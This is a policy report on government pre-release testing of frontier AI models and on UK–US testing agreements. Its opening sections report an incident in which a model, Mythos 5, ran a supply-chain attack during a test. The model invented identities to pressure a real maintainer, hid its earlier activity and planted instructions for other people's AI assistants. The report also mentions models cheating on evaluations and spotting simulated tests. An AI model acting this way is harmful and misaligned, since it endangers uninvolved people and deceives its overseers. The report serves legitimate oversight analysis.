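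On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

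To get its code accepted, the model researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, and planted hidden instructions meant for their AI coding assistants. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

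The attack failed because a human maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases came close to causing it.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so the figures show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it would be elsewhere.

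#### Two accounts of the cause

AISI put part of the blame on its own test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it was unsure whether models trained to behave well needed such instructions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. But faulty instructions cannot be the full explanation, because in some runs the model behaved the same way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

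In its first statement in August, Anthropic focused on testing methods and called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October the company was more critical of its model. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the company had found severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) still noted that AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, and that the test had run without the safeguards on the company's generally released models.

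The two accounts agree on the facts, but the main uncertainty is whether Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. It had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had made them up. If that was a genuine mistake, clearer instructions might have prevented the attack.

AISI's researchers tested this explanation in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They went back to the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code and condensed its earlier work into a summary, as is normal in long tasks. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

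After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This is strong evidence against an honest mistake, because the model could draw the right conclusion when asked but did not act on it.

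Mythos 5's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue.

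Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. That finding depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

#### The risks of testing

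Anthropic found a similar problem with a private testing company. In September 2026 it described four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that the company had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

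Testers need to give a model realistic conditions and few restraints to learn what it can do, but it can also do the most damage under those conditions. If something goes wrong, the test may harm people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer on GitHub.

Outside experts disagreed about how far AISI was at fault. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he too noted that it lacked purpose-built monitoring. Martin's criticism about monitoring seems right. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began,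 and AISI had no monitoring of the test itself as it ran.

UK AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and introduced monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test. It also checks that a task has a permitted solution. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it accepts that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

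An alternative is to simulate everything, including the internet and the people on it. AISI did this in its follow-up work, using another AI model to produce realistic responses. No outsider can get hurt, but a model that notices the simulation may behave differently from one that thinks its actions are real. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also suspect that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better partly because it was more aware that someone might be evaluating it. As models get better at spotting tests, simulated tests will probably become less informative.

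Anthropic has also responded by setting requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. This is sensible after two sets of incidents, but it means that the developer judges whether its examiner is secure enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the new precautions on 31 August, the day before the company launched Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test. The company has not connected the two events, and any link between them is a guess.

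The investigation also shows how well voluntary cooperation can work. Anthropic and AISI shared their findings, and a few researchers on each side read the complete records of what the model had done. AISI then published results that embarrassed both organisations. They also agreed to give the records to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. Neither side's published memorandum required any of these steps.

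### Whether testing changes a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a serious problem that AISI had found before the release. The institute tested whether the model would repeat the kind of attack seen in July. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

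That decision may have been defensible. AISI had run the test without the classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity in the released product. The attacks were also simulated, and this model's awareness of simulation had made other results hard to interpret. But OpenAI alone decided whether those reasons were good enough to go ahead.

None of the published test results described here is reported to have delayed or stopped a release. A developer may have postponed a launch privately after a bad result, since it can change its plans without giving a reason. Testing can also improve a model without delaying its release, for example if a tester finds a flaw early and the company fixes it in a week. Results like those for Mythos Preview can be useful even if the model doesn't change. AISI published them with advice to organisations on basic security, and defenders can see from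 its newer findings how quickly the threat is growing.

The harder case is a fault that a company cannot fix quickly, such as a tendency to deceive people in pursuit of a task. Better filters may contain it, but removing it could require more training and a later launch, which is expensive in a competitive market. The published evidence includes cases of companies fixing security flaws, where their interests and the government's largely coincide, but none of a company delaying a launch because a government tester was worried.

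Some faults will be discovered only after release. Mythos 5 already had users in June 2026, a month before AISI's test went wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology argues from the experience with Mythos Preview that pre-release testing is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, and renewing permission at intervals. Under the present agreements, a government can do part of this if the developer keeps cooperating after launch, but it grants no permission that it could renew or withdraw.

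## Agreements between countries to share testing

Few governments have a testing body that can examine a frontier model in depth, and most companies that build such models are American. Governments sign agreements between their testing institutes partly to address both problems. A country with a handful of testers can learn from one with many, and two well-equipped institutes can compare their results on the same model. But an agreement between governments does not oblige any company to give testers access to its models, and in autumn 2026 Britain found that its closest partner could also ask companies to withhold that access.

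### What crosses the border

Partners to an institute agreement can share testing methods, test software, staff, findings and, rarely, access to models. The table compares two agreements. The middle column covers the UK's 2024 memorandum with the United States and follows the UK government's summary. The last column covers the UK's memorandum with Australia and draws on the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* and the Australian Government's overview.

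| What they share | UK and US, April 2024 | UK and Australia, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A shared approach to evaluation, including infrastructure and processes | Best practice in evaluation |
| Staff | The institutes will "explore" exchanges | Exchanges are possible |
| Findings | Information from all their activities, within the limits of laws and contracts | Information on AI capabilities and risks; research findings |
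| Joint work | At least one joint test, on a publicly accessible model; technical research | Research on how to measure, test and manage risks |
| Access to models | Not in the summary | Not in either government's description |

The 2024 memorandum is the more ambitious of the two. The two institutes intended to make their research programmes "interoperable", so that each could build on the other's methods and results. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the institutes would work "seamlessly" on research, safety evaluations and guidance. Both governments also planned similar arrangements with other countries and hoped to agree on international testing standards.

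The Australian memorandum looks more like a plan for an established institute to help a new one. Britain will presumably provide most of the expertise at first. It gets a partner in another time zone, and in a few years Australia's institute may be able to offer it a second opinion.

Test software is the easiest thing for countries to share because it needs no agreement. AISI released Inspect, its software for running tests on language models, as open source in April 2024, and published dozens of ready-made tests that November. Any institute can download them. Staff exchanges help countries share knowledge that the software doesn't contain, such as how to get a model to perform as well as it can on a hard task. They cost more, and both agreements describe them in tentative terms.

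It is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum covered access to models. AISI said in a one-line account that the institutes had agreed to "share model access", but the official summary, dated the same day, does not include this. The only joint test it mentions is on a model that the public could already use. AISI may have been describing a clause that the summary left out, or only a hope. Neither institute owned the models, so neither could have shared them without asking the developer.

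### Why the company still has to agree

A developer that lets an institute test an unreleased model will normally set terms on who may see the results. A memorandum between two governments cannot change those terms, because the developer has not signed it. Under the 2024 memorandum, the institutes share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", which covers such terms. If AISI has promised OpenAI that it will keep a finding confidential, the memorandum gives it no right to send that finding to the US institute.

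The memorandum between Australia and Canada, which is public in full, has further limits. According to the Australian Government's text, it does not authorise sharing information that either government has classified, and it leaves intellectual property to separate documents such as licences and non-disclosure agreements. Each side is expected to keep the other's material confidential, but a side that intends to disclose something need only "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the other and tell the recipient that the material is confidential.

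The disclosure clause in the memorandum between Australia and Canada may well make developers uncomfortable. If a company told Australia's institute about a weakness in its safeguards that it had not yet fixed, Australia could pass the details to Canada, which could disclose them further after trying to warn Australia. The memorandum doesn't require either government to ask the company. The company would have to rely on the general law or its own contract with the Australian institute for protection, and a careful developer would use that contract to forbid the institute from sharing the details without its consent.

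The joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 avoided most of this difficulty. By then the American institute had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, so each institute could presumably get access directly from the developer. The agreement between the institutes only had to let them plan the work together and compare results.

Agreements between institutes add most when both countries already have the company's cooperation, and offer much less to a country that has none. Australia, for example, cannot use its memorandum with Britain to demand what AISI knows about an unreleased model, and a developer can decide what to share with each country.

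The limit on classified material may matter more now that American security agencies lead the pre-release review. Britain and the United States have long exchanged intelligence through channels that could also carry classified test results. A country with only a memorandum like the Australian–Canadian one would have no claim to those results.

### How a memorandum differs from a treaty

Unlike a treaty, a memorandum of this kind creates no obligations under international law, so either government can abandon it without breaking the law. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, even if no court can hear the complaint.

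Officials usually show in the wording whether an agreement is legally binding. The Australian–Canadian text, signed by civil servants rather than ministers, refers to "participants" instead of parties and describes what the two departments have reached as an "understanding". It rules out taking disputes to any national or international court, so the two sides can resolve disagreements about its meaning only by talking. Either can leave on six months' notice, although the notice period is unenforceable.

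The text does give the two sides 30 days to name the officials responsible and 180 days to write a joint workplan. An outsider who knew the dates could check whether they met both deadlines, which isn't possible for most promises in the British company memoranda.

An agreement's legal form also affects how much say a legislature gets. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and British governments normally put a treaty before Parliament before they ratify it. A memorandum that creates no obligations doesn't need to be ratified, so it usually doesn't go through these procedures. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, signed the memorandum with the United States on 1 April 2024. She informed MPs on 16 April in a written statement that did not ask for their approval, and a minister repeated it in the House of Lords (UK Parliament's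 *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)).

Making an agreement without formal review by Parliament seems reasonable when it covers an exchange of research methods, since few MPs would want to debate every staff exchange. It is harder to defend if the agreement becomes a main part of how a country oversees frontier models, because Parliament has then had no formal chance to ask whether the arrangement is strong enough.

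Governments could go much further by signing a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends one with compulsory audits for developers that use more than a set amount of computing power in training. The audits would cover their models, security and management. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, a power that no agreement between institutes gives anyone.

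Such a treaty would also be slow to negotiate. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations (individual calculations during training), a ten-thousandfold difference. The threshold would then need regular revision, since better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. And the United States would have to let foreign testers help decide what American companies may build, which the events of autumn 2026 suggest it is far from agreeing to.

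### Joint tests, and whether testers agree

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards, so the institutes had a reason to test the model quickly.

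They found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. AISI had said much the same about Mythos Preview only three months earlier. But Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at exploiting individual software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the leading American models achieved a full exploit, in which the target runs code of the attacker's choosing, in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, achieved none.

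This was an easy case for cooperation. The public could already use the model, and both governments wanted to know how it compared with American models. The work also suited CAISI's task of assessing adversaries' systems. AISI's published updates include no joint British and American report on an unreleased American model after the one on o1 in December 2024, the month before President Trump returned to office. The institutes may have continued this work privately, and in 2025 both helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security weaknesses.

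A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, runs joint exercises meant more to improve measurement than to judge a particular model. Australia has taken part in exercises on how countries test general-purpose models, how AI performs in different languages, and the risks of AI agents, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. The exercise on agents, which AISI reported in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks.

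These exercises are needed because two competent institutes can test the same model and get different results. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the wording of a prompt can alter a model's score considerably. The amount of computing power that testers allow can also affect the score. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. An institute that had tested Mythos Preview with half of AISI's token budget might have reported noticeably weaker performance.

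Cheating by models can also cause institutes' results to disagree. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If one institute checks the records and excludes successes achieved by cheating while another counts them, their scores will differ even if everything else is the same. Results can also differ by language, since a safeguard that works in English may be weaker in Korean or Japanese.

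A government that relies on another country's findings needs to know how the testers got them, including the prompts, the limits and the rules for counting a success, because a score alone is not much use. The network has been trying to agree on these details, but when it met in Seoul in July 2026 it was still working through what AISI's account called "open questions in AI measurement".

### The hold on British access in autumn 2026

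These arrangements faced their most serious test when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The US government had already restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and of Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards, in June 2026, which cut off foreign users. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to get the restrictions lifted, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

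#### September

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The Financial Times first reported that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access.

It is less clear why AISI was excluded. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to some American organisations, and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access at home and abroad. That suggests the government had some part in the decision, but not that it asked for AISI to be excluded. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to AISI's July findings about Mythos 5.

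In almost the same week, AISI did test OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had examined the model before its public release, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates to 3 September. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability the company calls "Critical". If there was already a general rule against giving AISI the most dangerous American models, OpenAI had either satisfied it or not applied it.

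On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

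Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The White House very probably made the request, since officials in two governments gave matching accounts, but neither its wording nor any legal basis for it is public.

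The senior official told Politico that the aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This explanation fits the June executive order, which lets the government see a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. It also fits AISI's test of Astra, provided that American officials had finished with Astra first. It fits the timing less well, because Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already out when the story appeared. It is unclear from the news reports when the White House made its request or whether AISI had missed the chance to test those three models.

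#### October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the hold and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day, Narayan, the British AI minister, said in London that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. He was "very confident" that AISI would get the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

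### Who decides what a foreign tester sees

When the Mythos 5.1 story was first reported, TNW suggested judging it by whether Anthropic gave AISI early access to its next frontier model. If it did, AISI's lack of early access to Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. The October reversal made early access to the next model more likely because it let American developers share models with AISI again if they chose to. By then, AISI had missed early access to one major model and perhaps a few others.

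The way Britain lost access is more worrying. By September 2026 it had a memorandum with the United States on testing, a clause on AISI and CAISI in the 2025 technology deal, and memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these prevented the hold, and as far as the published texts show, the hold did not breach any of them. The memoranda with the companies include no promise of testing before release. The summary of the 2024 agreement between the two governments includes no promise of access to unreleased models and does not rule out an American request to withhold them.

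A home government can therefore override a foreign tester's access, and may not need to use the law to do so. The White House only made a request, but Anthropic had been under American export restrictions a few months earlier and would have had good reason to cooperate whether or not it agreed.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more of this. In September he argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal counts somewhat against him, but his explanation of the American motive matches what the senior official later told Politico about American companies.

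A more hopeful reading is that diplomacy worked. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. The first report of the reversal came 17 days after the first report of the request, which is faster than most legal disputes between governments end.

It is unclear how much British lobbying contributed. The White House may have just finished its review. Its position on AI safety also seemed to be shifting more generally, since on 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The institutes' working relationship probably helped, because it gave American officials a reason to value AISI's work. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity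 than CAISI. When AISI doesn't get to test a model, the United States may lose useful findings too.

That mutual interest protects Britain better than any wording in the memoranda, but it depends on AISI staying good enough to be worth consulting. Smaller institutes have less to bargain with. If the White House asked American companies to withhold their models from Australia or Canada, it would lose very little by keeping that request in place.

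Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could stop a company from choosing to skip the test, but it would be less effective if a foreign government told the company not to hand over the model. The company would then have to disobey one of the two governments or keep the model out of Britain, and in September Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations anyway.

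## How long agreements last

An agreement can stop working in at least five ways, most of which leave the signed text in place. For example, the White House's request to withhold models from British testers left every memorandum in place, but while the request lasted, the memoranda were of little use for testing new American models.

- Its term can run out. This has not yet happened to any of the five published company agreements. Google DeepMind's British memorandum will be the first, in about December 2028.
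- One side can withdraw. No government or developer appears to have formally left a testing agreement so far. The nearest case is the American suspension of a technology deal with Britain in December 2025.
- The testing body can get a new mission, as the American one did in June 2025.
- A third party can intervene, as the White House did in September 2026 between AISI and two American companies.
- The parties can simply not use it. DSIT ran no trials under its OpenAI memorandum in the first seven months.

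### The American agreements after a change of government

The 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic have been through more political change than any other company agreements. The policy behind them began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. Axios credits the order with establishing the US AI Safety Institute. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. President Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

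The institute was part of NIST, an agency that Congress created and funds, so it continued after the order was revoked. Its memoranda with the companies also stayed in place.

The bigger change came on 3 June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and changed its purpose. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The center would now test for "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also look for "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In slides for its advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) confirmed that the center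 would stay inside the agency.

Testing with OpenAI and Anthropic continued. When NIST described its security work with them in September 2025, it said the center had helped American developers in this area "for the last year". That year began under Biden, so the new administration was in effect taking credit for work the old institute had started.

The center's leadership was much less stable than its testing. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. On 5 May NIST announced that it had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the new directives. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", which suggests they were still memoranda rather than contracts. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took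 over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A department official said Fall's appointment had always been interim. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the center still had no permanent head in early November, according to ABC News.

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025. On 29 September 2026 he ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and not to "acknowledge" the old term in official settings (Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The center received its third name within two weeks, very probably because of the order.

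This second renaming looks cosmetic. NIST lists the same "demonstrable risks" as it did in June 2025, in the same words, and has replaced "AI" with "SI" in the rest of the text.

### What survived and what changed

The center's access to models has lasted best, with OpenAI and Anthropic keeping their agreements and three more developers signing by May 2026. The center has also kept its methods, including testing before release and joint work with AISI. NIST has published technical guidance under all three names. The latest includes a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

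It is less clear how many of the staff remained. ABC News reported departures but did not say how many, and two directors left within four months. An agreement can outlast the people who know how to use it, and testing will probably be less useful to a developer that has to explain its model to a new team each year.

The stated purpose changed most. The center is now industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and one of its jobs is to track how American AI compares with foreign AI. The list of risks is also narrower than the word "safety" implied. It does not include models that deceive people or escape the limits of a test, which is what went wrong in July 2026. The list only gives examples, though, and the center has since done some work on the subject by issuing guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

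Commentators disagreed in 2025 about how much the first renaming mattered. FedScoop wrote that the body's primary role looked "more or less the same", while Carvao saw a deeper change of priorities. Both seem right, because FedScoop was describing the center's work and Carvao was describing its purpose. A company could have sent models to much the same testers throughout the period, while someone who had supported the institute for its original aims would have lost more.

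### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The American company agreements concern little besides AI. The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 put testing into a wider agreement, and the whole memorandum, including its clause on CAISI and AISI, depended on trade. According to TechInformed, it would become operative only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. It committed neither government to spend anything, and either could leave by giving written notice.

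In mid-December 2025, three months after the signing, officials confirmed that the United States had suspended its technology agreement with Britain. It did not need to give notice. The British side said the suspension followed American demands for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The American complaints concerned British food safety rules and digital regulation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work could resume (Free Malaysia Today, *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*, 2025).

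Talks restarted in February 2026 but stalled over online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. In June the business secretary, Peter Kyle, was still recommending the deal as a model for a partnership with the EU (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). By August Britain was willing to reconsider the tax, after the Trump administration said its threat of a 100% tariff was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In late October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as only partial and the deal's future as uncertain. Companies had also abandoned some of the investments they announced with the deal.

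None of these disputes involved testing AI models. Linking testing to trade might still make a government hesitate to abandon a testing clause, since it would lose a trade benefit too. But this only helps if both sides have about the same amount to lose, and here Britain was the side asking for the deal back.

The suspension seems to have done little damage to the testing. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the deal was still in doubt. They already had their own agreement from 2024 and years of working together, so they did not need the new clause. The suspension may have slowed or prevented other joint work that never became public. Two institutes whose only agreement was a clause in a stalled trade package would have been in a much worse position.

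### Are agreements more fragile than laws?

One reason to think agreements are fragile is that a single official can end one, usually without a vote, a hearing or a published reason. A commerce secretary could presumably end all five American agreements with companies in an afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the purpose of the body that runs them by issuing a statement. The companies are equally free to leave.

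So far, nobody has ended these agreements. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements outlasted the presidency in which they began and the executive order behind the institute. They then survived a change of mission and a renegotiation in which either company could have withdrawn. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, attributed the institute's survival in 2025 to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Britain is a weaker example because its change of prime minister, from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham, was within the same party. Burnham, who had taken over by August 2026, had signalled that he would drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism", according to Kirkwood, but AISI was still testing American models that autumn.

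The American record is good evidence that an agreement can survive a change of government, but weaker evidence that agreements generally last, because the new administration had its own uses for the center. It wanted to compare American models with Chinese ones, and by spring 2026 it was worried about AI hacking. Other agencies also had an interest in the testing. According to NIST, their evaluators could take part and gave regular feedback through a joint task force. A future president who saw no use for the results could stop the work with few formal obstacles.

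A statute is harder to remove than an agreement because the legislature must vote to repeal it. But a government that dislikes a law can still delay its start date or underfund the regulator, and a national government can try to override state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to combat state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented this as protection from the cost of complying with rules that vary between states.

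Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025 by signing his own, but he cannot repeal a state's law that way. His administration has to persuade a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it, and the law generally stays in force in the meantime. Companies may comply less eagerly with a law they expect to be overturned, so the administration's pressure can have some effect even if the lawsuits fail.

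A statute could also protect the testing body without regulating any company. The June 2026 House bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law, and it lists activities that the center "shall" carry out. A later secretary could not abolish the center or drop those activities by issuing a statement, but could still leave the director's job empty, and Congress could underfund the center.

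### Terms that would make agreements last longer

Governments could use the following terms to make agreements last longer without passing a law, although none would stop a president or prime minister determined to end one.

An agreement with a fixed term continues by default until a set date, when both sides can renegotiate. The term is most useful if it runs past the next election, because a new government then inherits a working arrangement and has to decide to end it. Google DeepMind's 36-month agreement will probably expire before that, since Britain need not hold a general election until the summer of 2029. Unlike an open-ended memorandum, a fixed-term agreement may lapse simply because nobody renews it.

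A notice period gives testers time to finish their work and the other side time to object. Australia and Canada chose six months. But notice clauses normally cover only withdrawal, and the most damaging interruptions so far have been a suspension and a request to withhold models. A better clause would require notice and written reasons for any pause in access, and would let testers finish testing the models they already had. The clause would not bind a third party such as the White House, but the company would still have to tell testers why access had stopped.

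If more departments sign an agreement, no single one can withdraw on behalf of the whole government. In the United States, the energy or defence department could sign alongside CAISI, since both already work with it on evaluations. CAISI has also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI (NIST). That gives another agency a practical reason to want the testing to continue. However, adding signatories slows negotiations and lets more officials block changes. These agencies all answer to the same president, so extra signatures offer less protection when the White House opposes an agreement than when only a department secretary does.

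Money probably matters more than any of these clauses. If a legislature sets aside funds specifically for testing frontier models, ministers cannot so easily abandon an agreement by moving the staff elsewhere. CAISI's $10 million a year is small for a body dealing with five developers, and access is of little use without staff to run the tests. A budget line also needs renewing, but unlike a memorandum, it regularly brings the subject back to the legislature.

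## What is published and what is kept secret

Outsiders can judge government testing only from what the governments and companies choose to publish. They would want to see the text of the agreement, a list of the models tested, the findings, and what the developer did about them. Britain and the United States disclose different parts of this information. The American pre-release review has its own column in the table because it is much more secret than CAISI's agreements.

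| | UK: AISI | US: CAISI's agreements | US: pre-release review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Broad memoranda public; any confidential access terms private | Announcements public; no full text | Executive order public; detailed rules withheld |
| Models tested | Some named in AISI's reports; no full list | A total (more than 40 evaluations by May 2026) and a few names | No list |
| Findings | Detailed reports on selected models | A few reports | None known |
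| Developer's response | A minister's totals; companies' own accounts | Accounts of selected fixes from NIST and the companies | None known |

The weak point in Britain's disclosure is that there is no public list of the models AISI has tested. In January 2026 a minister declined to say which developers had given AISI access before release. When AISI has published no report on a model, the public cannot tell whether the test went well, went badly or never took place. The public learned only from a press report that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

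The United States publishes announcements of its agreements instead of the agreements themselves. CAISI's announcement of its May 2026 agreements disappeared from its website after publication, for unclear reasons. Little was lost, because NIST's text is still available. But if an announcement like this disappeared permanently, outsiders would have no signed text to consult.

### The unpublished framework

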